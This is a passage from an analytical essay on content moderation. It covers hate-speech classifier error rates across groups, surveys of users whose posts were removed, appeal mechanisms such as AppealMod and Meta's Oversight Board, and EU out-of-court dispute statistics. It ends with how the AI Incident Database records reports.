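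Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found in *Lost in Moderation* (2025) that moderation services miss some hateful text and flag some harmless text. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. The texts came from datasets in which people had labelled each one as hateful or harmless. The services return scores and customers decide what to remove, so the error rates depend partly on the cut-off.

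| Service | Explicit posts: harmless but flagged | Explicit posts: hateful but passed | Veiled posts: harmless but flagged | Veiled posts: hateful but passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

The first two columns come from a dataset of short posts with openly hateful language, and the last two from one that focuses on stereotypes and insinuation. On a third dataset, of longer comments, Amazon flagged only 7.5% of harmless texts and Perspective 3.3%, while Google still flagged 58%.

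The services were especially likely to flag harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people and to miss hateful text about disabled, Asian and Latino people. The paper gives separate error rates for only a few groups. In the worst case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 partly machine-written sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless sentences. Otherwise, the paper mostly reports how well the scores separate hateful from harmless text, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. On the short explicit posts about Jewish people, Google's service scored 31% and OpenAI's 93%.

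Both kinds of error arise because the services rely heavily on words that name a group. Hartmann and colleagues tested this by changing only one word in a sentence. Averaged across the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 for toxicity and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, well below the 0.33 for "Being White is fun", which fits the finding that the services miss more of the hate aimed at Asian people. Veiled abuse may not name a group, so the services can't rely on this cue to detect it.

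A classifier could easily learn to treat identity words as evidence of hate. In the dataset of explicit posts, people had labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences containing the identity words from this test, and 97% of those containing words for Muslims. A system trained on similar data would associate these words with abuse, which would be accurate for that data but not for a news report or a diary.

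Two of the researchers read a sample of the errors. Counter-speech, which answers or condemns someone else's hate, made up 6% to 9% of each service's wrongly flagged texts. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's, 6% of Amazon's and 4% of Microsoft's, but none of Google's or Perspective's. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech. The two researchers also thought that 2% to 13% of the texts counted as wrongly flagged were in fact hateful, and that 7% to 12% of those counted as missed were not, so the published error rates are somewhat too high.

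### What filtering prevents

Among the explicit posts, the same services caught between 79% and 96% of the hateful ones, and much of that hate was aimed at the groups whose harmless speech they also flagged. Someone who leaves a platform because of constant abuse loses her audience too. A customer who raises the cut-off to protect harmless posts about gay people will also let through more hatred of gay people, unless the service gets better at telling the two apart.

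Other evidence suggests that removal reduces hate as well as hiding it. *X under Musk's leadership*, a study of hate speech on X, cites research in which the followers of prominent offensive users posted less toxic content after the platform removed those users. It also cites a study that found less hate speech across Reddit after the site banned hateful communities. These findings concern bans on people and communities, so they support automatic filtering of single sentences only indirectly. Stranisci and colleagues cite a study in which filtering toxic text out of training data made models produce less unsafe output but also lowered their benchmark scores.

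Behrensen (2023), in *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*, considers automated hate speech filters indispensable for platforms, but argues that making them better at judging bias and context also helps bad-faith governments and companies suppress speech they dislike. This is a reason to control who sets the rules, but a weak reason to keep a filter that cannot tell a victim's account from an attack.

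### Testimonial injustice without a prejudiced hearer

On Fricker's 2007 account, testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer, and a word list has no beliefs about anyone. Some philosophers nevertheless apply the term to software. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief (2023)* cites Giorgia Pozzi's suggestion that systems predicting opioid misuse may commit testimonial injustice against patients. On a BMJ blog, Pozzi describes Kathryn, a woman in acute pain who could not get medication because such a system had given her a high risk score, although she had never misused drugs. Her case differs from training filters in that clinic staff could have listened to her instead of trusting the score, whereas a filter can delete a sentence that no employee ever reads.

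Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, discusses prejudice against what a speaker says rather than against the speaker. This is closer to how a filter reacts to words, but it still requires a person who holds the prejudice, and whoever compiled a list of sexual terms may have wanted only to keep out pornography.

Anderson's institutional account fits better because it concerns the rule. These filters in effect use clean vocabulary as a marker of acceptable speech. Anyone can describe a burglary without using a word from Hatebase, but the woman at the station cannot quote what the men shouted without using one. That standard is harder for her to meet because of what they did to her, which makes the inequality difficult to defend. Discounting her post is also unwarranted, since a quoted slur is poor evidence that the writer is abusing anyone. If a platform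 blocks her post under such a rule and offers no effective way to correct the mistake, it is reasonable to call this "structural testimonial injustice".

The term fits training filters less well than platform filters. A platform filter keeps a person's post from the readers she wrote it for. Someone who writes a web page is not addressing the developer, and may well prefer to stay out of the training data. Removing her page from that data does not make her own readers believe her less. The stronger complaint is that the model learns about abuse from fewer of the people who suffered it, which could leave it with poorer concepts for what they went through. Neither Stranisci and Hardmeier nor Stranisci and colleagues measured this effect, because they did not train a model on the filtered text.

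Developers can also use a flag without deleting the flagged text. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text, left it in the data and used the labels later. Customers of moderation services can similarly send doubtful posts to a person instead of removing them automatically. Jigsaw advises against leaving the decision entirely to its Perspective tool.

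## Who loses posts on social media and who appeals

Tests of a filter show which sentences it flags, but not whose posts are removed. The platforms have records that would show this, but outsiders rarely see them. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) point out in *(In)visible moderation* that this makes bias in moderation hard to assess. Researchers have therefore mostly asked users what they have had removed.

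### Two surveys of removed posts

*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) reports two surveys of American adults. The first asked 909 people whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down a post of theirs, or their whole account, "for reasons you disagreed with". Overall, 29% had lost a post and 12% an account. The researchers deliberately recruited many trans, LGBTQ and non-white people, along with 100 conservatives, so the comparisons between groups matter more than these overall rates, which do not describe Americans in general.

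Among trans respondents, 46% reported losing a post, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents. So did 34% of conservatives and 25% of moderates. After adjustment for age, education, income and other traits, the odds of losing a post were 3.2 times as high for trans people as for others, and 1.8 times as high for conservatives as for moderates. Black respondents' odds were 1.4 times those of white respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Their odds of losing an account were 2.5 times those of white respondents (16% compared with 10% before adjustment).

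In the second survey, 207 conservative, trans or Black people described what a site had removed, and two of the researchers sorted their answers. Conservatives reported losing misinformation (14 of 70), posts about Covid and offensive posts more often than the others did. One had written about hating LGBT people. Trans respondents more often reported losing posts that followed the rules but that sites removed as "adult" (14 of 66), and criticism of dominant groups such as men (10 of 66). One came out as trans on Facebook and lost the post within an hour, and another lost videos of cats playing. Black respondents more often reported losing posts about racism (11 of 100).

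Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while trans and Black users tended to lose posts that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. The counts don't fit this division neatly. Politics was the most common subject of removed posts in every group, at 21% to 24%, and as many Black respondents had lost adult material that broke the rules as had lost posts about racism. The researchers also worked from people's descriptions of the posts, not the posts themselves. They disclose that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black. One conservative lost a post predicting that 2% of children would catch Covid when schools reopened, and it isn't obvious whether that was misinformation or a poor forecast.

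Some removals broke the platform's own rules. Facebook allows nudity in posts about gender-confirmation surgery, yet it removed one respondent's link to an educational blog about it. A harder case is the removal of a post in which someone wrote "Men are trash" about their own sexual assault. Sites often treat an insult to a dominant group like an insult to a marginalised one, and Haimson and colleagues object that this ignores who has power over whom. But taking power into account would require a platform to know who was speaking, and identity checks are a problem for trans users. One respondent lost a new Facebook account because he had no ID in his chosen name.

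### What self-reports can show

To answer yes in the first survey, someone must have lost a post, noticed, remembered it and disagreed with the reason. Trans and cisgender respondents could therefore have lost posts equally often and still answered differently. Suppose half of each group lost a post, and 92% of the trans people who lost one disagreed with the reason, compared with 52% of the cisgender people who did. Then 46% of all trans respondents and 26% of all cisgender respondents would answer yes, which matches the survey's results.

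A difference in disagreement that large seems unlikely. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users who had lost posts, in which only 18% thought the removal was appropriate. For conservatives and moderates, a much smaller difference in disagreement (68% against 50%) would account for the whole gap. That would fit *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship*, a Tech Policy Press review that found little evidence that platforms moderate conservatives more because of their politics.

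The first survey also had no questions about how often people posted, or about what. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024), a survey of 627 British TikTok users, included both. About 13% of respondents said TikTok had removed something of theirs. The rate was 11% for Black respondents and 12% for white ones. Five of the 20 trans respondents reported a removal, about twice the rate among everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. In samples this small, even a gap as wide as the one in the American survey would reach significance only about half the time, so the TikTok results neither confirm the earlier finding about trans users nor count much against it.

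Disabled respondents reported significantly more removals than others, even when Ungless and colleagues compared only people who had posted on sensitive or controversial subjects. It is sensible to allow for what people post, because this can explain differences between groups. For instance, more men than women had lost posts that some might find offensive because more men had posted them.

But adjusting for what people post about can hide the harm that researchers are looking for. Over half of the trans respondents had posted about being part of a minority, compared with 13% of the others. If TikTok wrongly removed such posts at the same rate no matter who wrote them, the gap between the groups would disappear after the adjustment, even though trans people would still lose far more posts that broke no rule.

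### From a flag to an appeal

According to INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal content reported through the channel that EU law requires, and in many cases platforms never assessed ordinary users' reports. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up. When expert organisations flagged illegal content through special channels, platforms removed over 85% of it. Expert status works here as a marker of credibility in Anderson's sense, and a reasonable one, because practised organisations presumably send better reports. But a person without such an organisation behind her may wait weeks with an equally good complaint.

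Which posts are removed also depends on who moderates them. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used 16,221 Americans' judgments of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They repeatedly simulated a team of 20 moderators drawn from these people, had one member decide on each comment, and measured how much of what each group found toxic was removed. Teams drawn from a pool that was 10% male removed 22.5% of what women found toxic, compared with 12% when the pool was 90% male. Black people got the least protection under all four realistic pools that Chen and Lee tried, including one matched to the American population.

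The size of these effects is uncertain because the removal decisions and toxicity ratings come from the same survey. A moderator's own rating of a comment may count towards her group's rating. If so, moderators appear to protect their own group partly because their removal decisions match their own toxicity ratings.

People whose posts disappear have to find out before they can appeal. About 14% of the TikTok respondents believed the platform had limited the reach of their videos, which users typically infer from low view counts, but they had no decision to appeal. Platforms notify users more reliably when a government has asked for the removal. Turner (2026) says in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta now notifies users in nearly all cases where it restricts content for violating local law.

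Some users do not know why their post was removed or why they were banned, even when they have been given a reason. In the survey of 907 Reddit users, 37% did not understand why they had lost their post. In a Reddit pilot reported in *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), 11 of the 34 banned users who completed an appeal form said they did not know why they were banned, although the ban message gave the reason.

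It is less clear how many people don't know that they can appeal. On Reddit, the first reply to a ban message counts as the appeal, so some people probably appeal without realising it, by swearing at the moderators. Others do not know what to say. Atreja and colleagues cite research in which many users had no idea how to persuade a moderator, and most appeal systems gave them no space to explain themselves. Meta has since begun letting people add context when they appeal against a removal for hate speech, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*. (The Board is a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions.)

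Meta also gives some users a reason not to appeal. Since early 2025, users it finds to have broken certain rules for the first time have been able to either appeal or avoid a strike on their account by completing an educational exercise. In three months, about 7.8 million people opened the notice and nearly 3 million started the exercise. For someone wrongly accused, the exercise may well be safer, since an appeal can fail, but choosing it leaves an uncontested violation on record.

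People may also keep quiet because they expect nobody to believe them, which would be testimonial smothering. The evidence is indirect. Atreja and colleagues cite users who described appealing as "speaking into a void", and others who found it burdensome and useless to report harassment. But expecting no answer is different from expecting disbelief. Haimson and colleagues cite press reports of Black activists who use slang and emojis to get posts about racism past Facebook's moderation. This is closer to Dotson's idea because the activists change their words for a listener who has misjudged them before. However, they are posting rather than appealing, and they still get their message out. To find smothering in appeals, researchers would have to ask people why they didn't appeal.

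### Extra questions for banned users

Moderators have good reasons to make appeals harder. Reddit's moderators are volunteers, and a banned user's one-line appeal can take them far longer to investigate than it took to write. Some users write only to insult them. Atreja and colleagues therefore built AppealMod, a bot that asks banned users for more information before a moderator sees their appeal. They tested it for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members.

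The researchers randomly split 880 users who appealed their bans into two groups. One group wrote to the moderators as usual. The bot sent the other group a form that asked what they had done and why, whether they would act differently in future, and which rule had led to the ban. They also had to pick which of five comments the community should allow. The moderators couldn't see these users' messages until the users had finished.

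| | Usual process | Extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

People who completed the form took a median of just under five minutes, and 70% of users never finished it. Of the 57 people whose first message was toxic, 52 gave up. Atreja and colleagues write that the people who gave up were either insincere or toxic, but 259 of the 311 abandoned appeals (83%) were not toxic by the team's automated measure, and nobody established whether those were sincere. People whose first message resembled successful past appeals were more likely to finish. The form therefore deterred weak appeals more than strong ones, but it may have deterred some strong ones too.

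Moderators granted 11.0% of appeals under the usual process and 9.5% with the form. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a serious loss. The 95% interval runs from 5.5 points lower to 2.5 points higher with the form, so the form might have prevented as many as half of the successful appeals, or none. Different users may also have succeeded, even though the totals were similar. The completed forms gave moderators more information, which may have persuaded some to grant appeals they would otherwise have refused, offsetting the loss of deserving users who gave up.

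The questions also suit a guilty person better than an innocent one. Moderators told the researchers they were more likely to reinstate people who apologised and less likely to reinstate people who did not accept their mistake. But they also acknowledged that they sometimes ban people wrongly, for example because they missed a joke. A woman banned for quoting a slur someone shouted at her can truthfully say only that she would do it again, and a moderator looking for remorse may take that as defiance.

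Atreja and colleagues collected no demographic information, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the form deters some groups more than others. The form was only in English, and they suspect this made it harder for people with another first language. They leave the question to future research, noting that other moderation measures have disproportionately harmed marginalised users.

The bot was clearly worth having for the moderators, since it spared them 311 appeals, including nearly all the abusive ones. How much it harmed sincere users is unknown, but a community could find out with fairly little work. Moderators could read a random 50 of the hidden appeals to estimate how many they would have granted.

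### Organised false flagging

Flags can also be insincere. In *SoK*, a review of moderation practice, Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022) note that a platform might delete a post once enough users have flagged it. A few dozen people in a group chat could then coordinate their flags to remove almost any post.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because users who lose a post rarely learn who flagged it. Three of the 207 people in the second American survey described mass reporting. The TikTok respondents guessed that when posts that broke no rule were removed, the most likely reason was that other users had reported them. Ungless and colleagues cite research on reporting campaigns against sex workers and LGBTQ people.

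False flagging weakens the case for demanding more effort from people who appeal. If twenty people each spend a minute flagging the same ten posts, and the platform removes them all, the target has ten appeals to write. At five minutes each, the appeals take her 50 minutes, while the flaggers spent 20 minutes in total. Adding questions to deter insincere appeals would take more of her time and make false flagging more damaging.

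Questioning the people who flag posts, instead of the people whose posts are flagged, would shift the burden, but victims of harassment already find reporting a chore. A better remedy is to stop the number of flags from deciding whether a post is removed. A platform could treat a burst of flags as a single complaint, have a person review posts before removing them, and let the target contest all the removals in one appeal. A sincere user who flags a post during a coordinated campaign would lose little, as long as someone still judges the post on its merits.

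### Appeals to Meta's Oversight Board

Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals process can appeal to the Oversight Board, and Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals, a third more than the year before. It issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Users select their region when they submit a case.

| Region | Share of appeals, 2024 |
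|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 33% |
| Europe | 25% |
| Asia Pacific and Oceania | 14% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 12% |
| Central and South Asia | 7% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3% |

The geographic spread of Meta's users is very different from that of the appeals. The United States and Canada have about 5% of the world's people but sent a third of the appeals. India has more Facebook users than the United States, yet all of Central and South Asia sent 7%. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people and sent 3%, although a smaller share of its people are online.

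This is a large reporter skew if wrongful decisions are distributed in roughly the same way as users, but nobody outside Meta knows whether they are. Meta may remove fewer posts in languages that its systems handle badly. If so, speakers of those languages would have less to appeal and would face more abuse. They may also be less likely to know about the Board.

The Board chooses its own cases, so it could correct the skew or make it worse. Its annual report gives no regional breakdown of these cases. In *Algorithms, appeals, and avenues*, Chala collected 128 of the Board's published decisions and found the location information too uneven for a proper geographic analysis. African cases seemed sparse to Chala, despite research on how Facebook's list of dangerous individuals and organisations has affected Oromo activists in Ethiopia.

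Counting cases may understate what the Oversight Board does for people who never appeal. The Board advised Meta to relax its rule on "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". Using it to refer to people Meta considers dangerous had led to more removals than any other word. After Meta changed the rule, the Board counted 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among widely viewed content. Events in the region may explain some of the rise, but the new rule applies to everyone who uses the word, whether or not they have heard of the Board.

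The Board also hears from people who have not brought a case. In 2022, it invited public comments on Instagram's removal of posts that showed two trans users without shirts, giving other trans users a chance to describe their own experience (Hindi 2024, writing for the University of Michigan).

Until late 2025, however, the Board had not reviewed Meta's approach to disabling accounts. Turner lists that review among the Board's new work. In the first American survey, losing an account was the only loss that Black respondents reported significantly more often than white respondents.

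## Independent appeals in the European Union

Users in the European Union have a right to an outside review, unlike people who appeal to the Oversight Board, which picks its own cases. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. It requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to tell the user why. The user can complain through the platform's internal system, take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, or do both. People who report a post can also go to one of these bodies if the platform leaves the post up, as the Dutch regulator ACM explains.

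The outside body normally has 90 days to decide, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide from the Czech regulator CTU. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but both sides must take part in good faith, and the user can still go to court. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven certified bodies, all currently free to users. The platform pays the fees no matter who wins, and they argue that this rewards the bodies for the quantity of their decisions rather than the quality.

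Few complaints about platforms' moderation decisions reach an outside body. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. If internal complaints were spread evenly over the two years, users made more than 20,000 for every one of these disputes.

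### One year of disputes

The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe, a not-for-profit body in Dublin that started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust and now charges platforms a fee for each decision. According to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, it is certified to judge whether platforms have applied their own terms and conditions. It does not judge whether a post is illegal. Its remit still covers most moderation decisions, because platforms made 99% of theirs under their own rules in early 2025.

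Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 counts more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within the centre's remit and came with enough information. By the end of March, the centre had made 10,285 decisions. Its reviewers saw the disputed content in 2,907 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59%) of those. In the other 7,378, they ruled for the user without seeing the content.

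| What the platform did | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Platform overturned after review | Decisions without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left up a reported post | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

Hate speech was the most common subject. The centre reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported as hate speech, and it overturned 1,006 of them, or 70%. The rate varied by platform:

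| Platform | Reported hate speech left up | All reported posts left up | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 83% of 291 | 63% of 564 | 49% of 83 |
| Instagram | 74% of 565 | 71% of 770 | 47% of 167 |
| Facebook | 61% of 385 | 55% of 599 | 55% of 341 |
| YouTube | 58% of 192 | 53% of 227 | No figure |

The centre also reviewed 77 cases in which a platform had removed a post as hate speech, and it overturned 35 of the removals (45%). Platforms therefore make mistakes both when they remove posts and when they leave them up, but almost 95% of the reviewed disputes over hate speech came from people who wanted a post taken down. The figures provide little information about people who lose a post because they quoted or answered someone else's abuse.

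### Default decisions

When the centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may make a "default decision" in the user's favour. Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure* reserve this for cases in which the platform has supplied too little for the centre to tell whether the platform's decision was right. If a reported post is still online, reviewers can often follow the user's link, which is why they examined about two-thirds of those cases but only a third of the cases about removed posts.

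Decisions made by default, because a platform did not send the content, should not count as evidence that the platform made a mistake. Adding them to the reviewed cases would raise Appeals Centre Europe's reversal rate from 59% to 88%. The effect is largest for suspended accounts. In its *Transparency Report* for November 2024 to August 2025, the centre found against platforms in more than 90% of suspension disputes, mostly by default. In the later report, which separates default decisions from reviewed ones, reviewers who saw the content disagreed with the platform in only 35% of these disputes.

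The reviewed cases may not resemble the missing ones either. A platform might find it easier to locate recent posts, or might send the content more readily when it expects to win. Among reviewed cases about removed posts, the reversal rate was 52%. For all decided removals, the rate would be about 17% if the platform had been right in every defaulted case and about 84% if it had been wrong in every one. The true rate is probably well inside that range, but the data do not show where.

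Outside review is weakest for suspensions, the kind of loss that stood out among Black respondents in the American survey. The centre began taking these disputes in June 2025, and users sent it more than 14,000 between then and March 2026. Over 5,000 were eligible, but platforms supplied usable content in fewer than 150 of those, or under 3%. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

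Platforms often refuse, arguing that they acted against a user's behaviour and that the Act covers only decisions about information the user shared. *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), by the ODS Network, an association of the certified bodies, accepts this argument for conduct such as spreading malware or running several accounts to inflate engagement. It rejects the argument when a platform suspends someone after several strikes, because each strike was for a particular post. The network's members earn fees from such disputes, so they have an interest in a broad reading of the law. But one refusal the network reproduces cites "account integrity and authenticity" policies without naming a post or a specific rule, so nobody can check whether it is justified.

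Other figures need the same care. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a German body where two of them work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. Where User Rights expected a platform to supply restricted content, it decided 66% of cases on the basis of missing information, almost always for the user. Among cases that received a substantive legal review, it found the platform's decision unjustified in 72.1%. Google has supplied especially little to Appeals Centre Europe. The centre asked it for more than 850 items between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two, according to the centre's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

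When a user wins by default, nobody has weighed her account of what happened against the platform's, and the platform has learned nothing about whether it misapplied its rule. The centre says that frustrated users write to it every week.

### Who brings disputes

Between November 2024 and August 2025, the centre received eligible disputes from every EU country, with the most from Poland (637), France (416) and Italy (401). In the year to March 2026, France had the most, followed by Belgium, Italy, Spain and Germany. Relative to population, Belgium ranked first, followed by Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia.

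Much of this ranking depends on a few organisations. In the earlier period, 209 eligible disputes came from Lithuania, or about 72 per million people, and 317 came from Germany, or about four per million. Lithuania's rate was higher because civil society groups there had taken up the new procedure, not because Lithuanians had met eighteen times as much wrongful moderation. 91% of the country's disputes concerned hate speech. In Spain, individual users sent the disputes, most often about nudity.

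The disputed posts in that first period were in more than 50 languages, most often English, followed by Polish, French, Italian and Lithuanian. But Appeals Centre Europe's *FAQs* list only seven languages for submitting a dispute: Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. A Slovak or Hungarian speaker who knows none of these can't use the system without help. Polish was a late addition, yet Poland led the first ranking because its organisations could work in another language. Such groups partly correct the skew in who reports harm, but only for the harms they have chosen to monitor.

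Platforms also influence who brings disputes to the centre. In August 2025, 36% of respondents to the centre's survey had heard of it from a platform. Facebook and Instagram mentioned outside bodies clearly in their appeals process, while TikTok did so in small grey text at the bottom of the screen when a user wanted a post removed. The centre thinks this difference largely explains why it gets more disputes about Meta.

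Some people give up on reporting content before the platform makes a decision they could dispute. Users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach Meta's tool for reporting illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's commitment to cut this to two clicks binding and gave it four months to comply. Easier reporting could bring in people who would once have given up, so disputes could rise even if moderation improves.

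### No figures by ethnicity, gender or disability

The centre's rules list what a user must provide, including an email address, the platform's reference number for the decision and a statement of up to 3,500 characters. Ethnicity, gender and disability are not on the list, and neither report breaks down disputes by any of them. So the data cannot show whether platforms reject well-founded reports from Roma people, women or disabled people more often than those from others.

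The subject of a dispute does not show whether the complainant belonged to the group attacked. Many of the posts attacked Roma people, migrants, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQI+ people, but someone who reported an anti-Roma post need not be Roma, and the complainant was often an organisation. A high reversal rate for such posts suggests that platforms protect these groups badly, but it does not show that platforms discount reports from members of these groups.

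The centre could add voluntary background questions to its survey, which about seven in ten people completed in August 2025. Even then, a higher reversal rate for women could mean that platforms wrongly rejected more of their reports, or that women disputed only the clearest cases.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In the Euronews article *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes*, Davies says the centre's figures show that platforms are "systematically failing" to enforce their hate speech rules. That may be true, but the 70% rate can't establish it because it covers only disputed decisions.

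As with thumbs-up ratings, the result depends on who responds. Suppose a platform leaves up 100,000 reported posts and is wrong about 5,000 of them. If people dispute 4.5% of the wrong decisions and 0.1% of the correct ones, an outside body receives 225 valid complaints and 95 invalid ones. It overturns 70% of the decisions it sees, although the platform was right 95% of the time. It would also overturn 70% if half of all the decisions were wrong and people were a little over twice as likely to dispute a wrong decision as a correct one. In principle, the true error rate could even exceed 70% if people were more likely to dispute correct decisions than wrong ones.

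The centre's figures seem to depend heavily on the mix of cases. In its first report, it disagreed with TikTok in about 28% of the cases it reviewed. In the second, which overlaps with the first by five months, it did so in about 61% of reviewed disputes over posts. A change that large is more likely to come from different complaints, including many from organisations that specialise in hate speech, than from worse moderation. TikTok's 83% and YouTube's 58% also come from different complainants and posts, so they do not show that TikTok is the worse moderator.

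The overall rate has since risen again, to 74% for October 2025 to September 2026. By then, scams had become the largest category of eligible disputes. The centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases where platforms had left up a reported scam, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). If the rate for everything else had stayed at 59%, scams would explain the whole rise only if they made up about 56% of the reviewed cases. They may not have been that common, but they probably explain part of the rise.

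The gap between the 30% that platforms reverse internally and the 52% that outside bodies overturned also does not show how many mistakes the internal system leaves uncorrected. Users can go straight to an outside body, and those who do are a tiny and unusual fraction of the people who complain.

A reversal is also a judgment and may be mistaken. In one case, a French user reported a Facebook post claiming that people who do not identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. Meta found no violation. The centre overturned the decision, citing the stated purpose of Meta's policy and the company's general principles, but another careful reviewer might have sided with Meta. The centre's report gives no figure for how often two of its reviewers agree on the same post.

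### What the hate speech figures support

The data show that in one year, platforms left up at least about 1,000 posts that someone had reported as hate speech and that professional outside reviewers judged to break the platforms' own rules. Some of the platforms' decisions were debatable, but many can't have been. In March 2026, an organisation called Vigilia Tech disputed hundreds of racist Instagram comments about a Champions League match. Many compared Black footballers to monkeys, which Meta's rules expressly forbid. The centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes by the time of its report, and it overturned Meta's decision in all of them.

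Three organisations seem to have made most of the complaints: digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. Together they brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes over posts left up, and the centre sided with them in 68%. If all of these disputes concerned hate speech, the centre sided with the other complainants about three-quarters of the time. The organisations' expertise therefore does not seem to have raised the 70% rate, though the other complainants were also determined enough to pursue a dispute.

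In these thousand or so cases, the reports deserved more credibility than the platforms gave them. This is a credibility deficit judged against an outside standard, which most evidence about moderation lacks. It still falls well short of testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. Someone who flags a post is mainly asking a moderator to look at it, and the moderator can then read the post without trusting anyone's word. According to the centre, the great majority of digiQ's disputes concerned posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platform had never assessed. A report that nobody reads is ignored rather than disbelieved, which can happen without prejudice.

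The reporter's word matters more when recognising an insult takes local knowledge, as with a slur that a moderator in another country wouldn't know. If platforms handle reports in Slovak worse than equally sound reports in English because they employ too few people who read Slovak, we could call that arrangement unjust on Anderson's account. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of digiQ's reviewed disputes, which is consistent with this explanation. But testing it would require error rates for a random sample of reports in each language, which only the platforms could supply.

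Winning disputes has so far changed little for these organisations. Of more than 1,000 decisions on their disputes, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. The platforms had rejected the rest or not replied, so most of the posts the centre found to be hateful stayed online. User Rights reports that results depend heavily on the company. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% on Meta's platforms.

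## Who supplies the AI Incident Database

Ratings, flags and appeals mostly stay with the company or body that receives them. Someone who wants a harm on the public record can report it to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which covers every kind of AI system. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting it in late 2018 so that AI developers could learn from past failures as airlines do. By spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents.

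### How a report becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report by entering the web address, title, author, date and text of a published source into an online form. An editor then checks whether the source describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played an important part. The source must describe a specific event, and the harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. The editor also asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

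If the event is already in the database, the editor adds the new source to the existing entry. Ten articles about one robotaxi crash therefore count as one incident, and a later lawsuit or regulator's finding usually goes in the same entry. For a new event, the editor writes a title and a short description, and lists the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties.

The database does not require proof of harm. Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" when the facts are disputed, and they can add a note about what remains uncertain.

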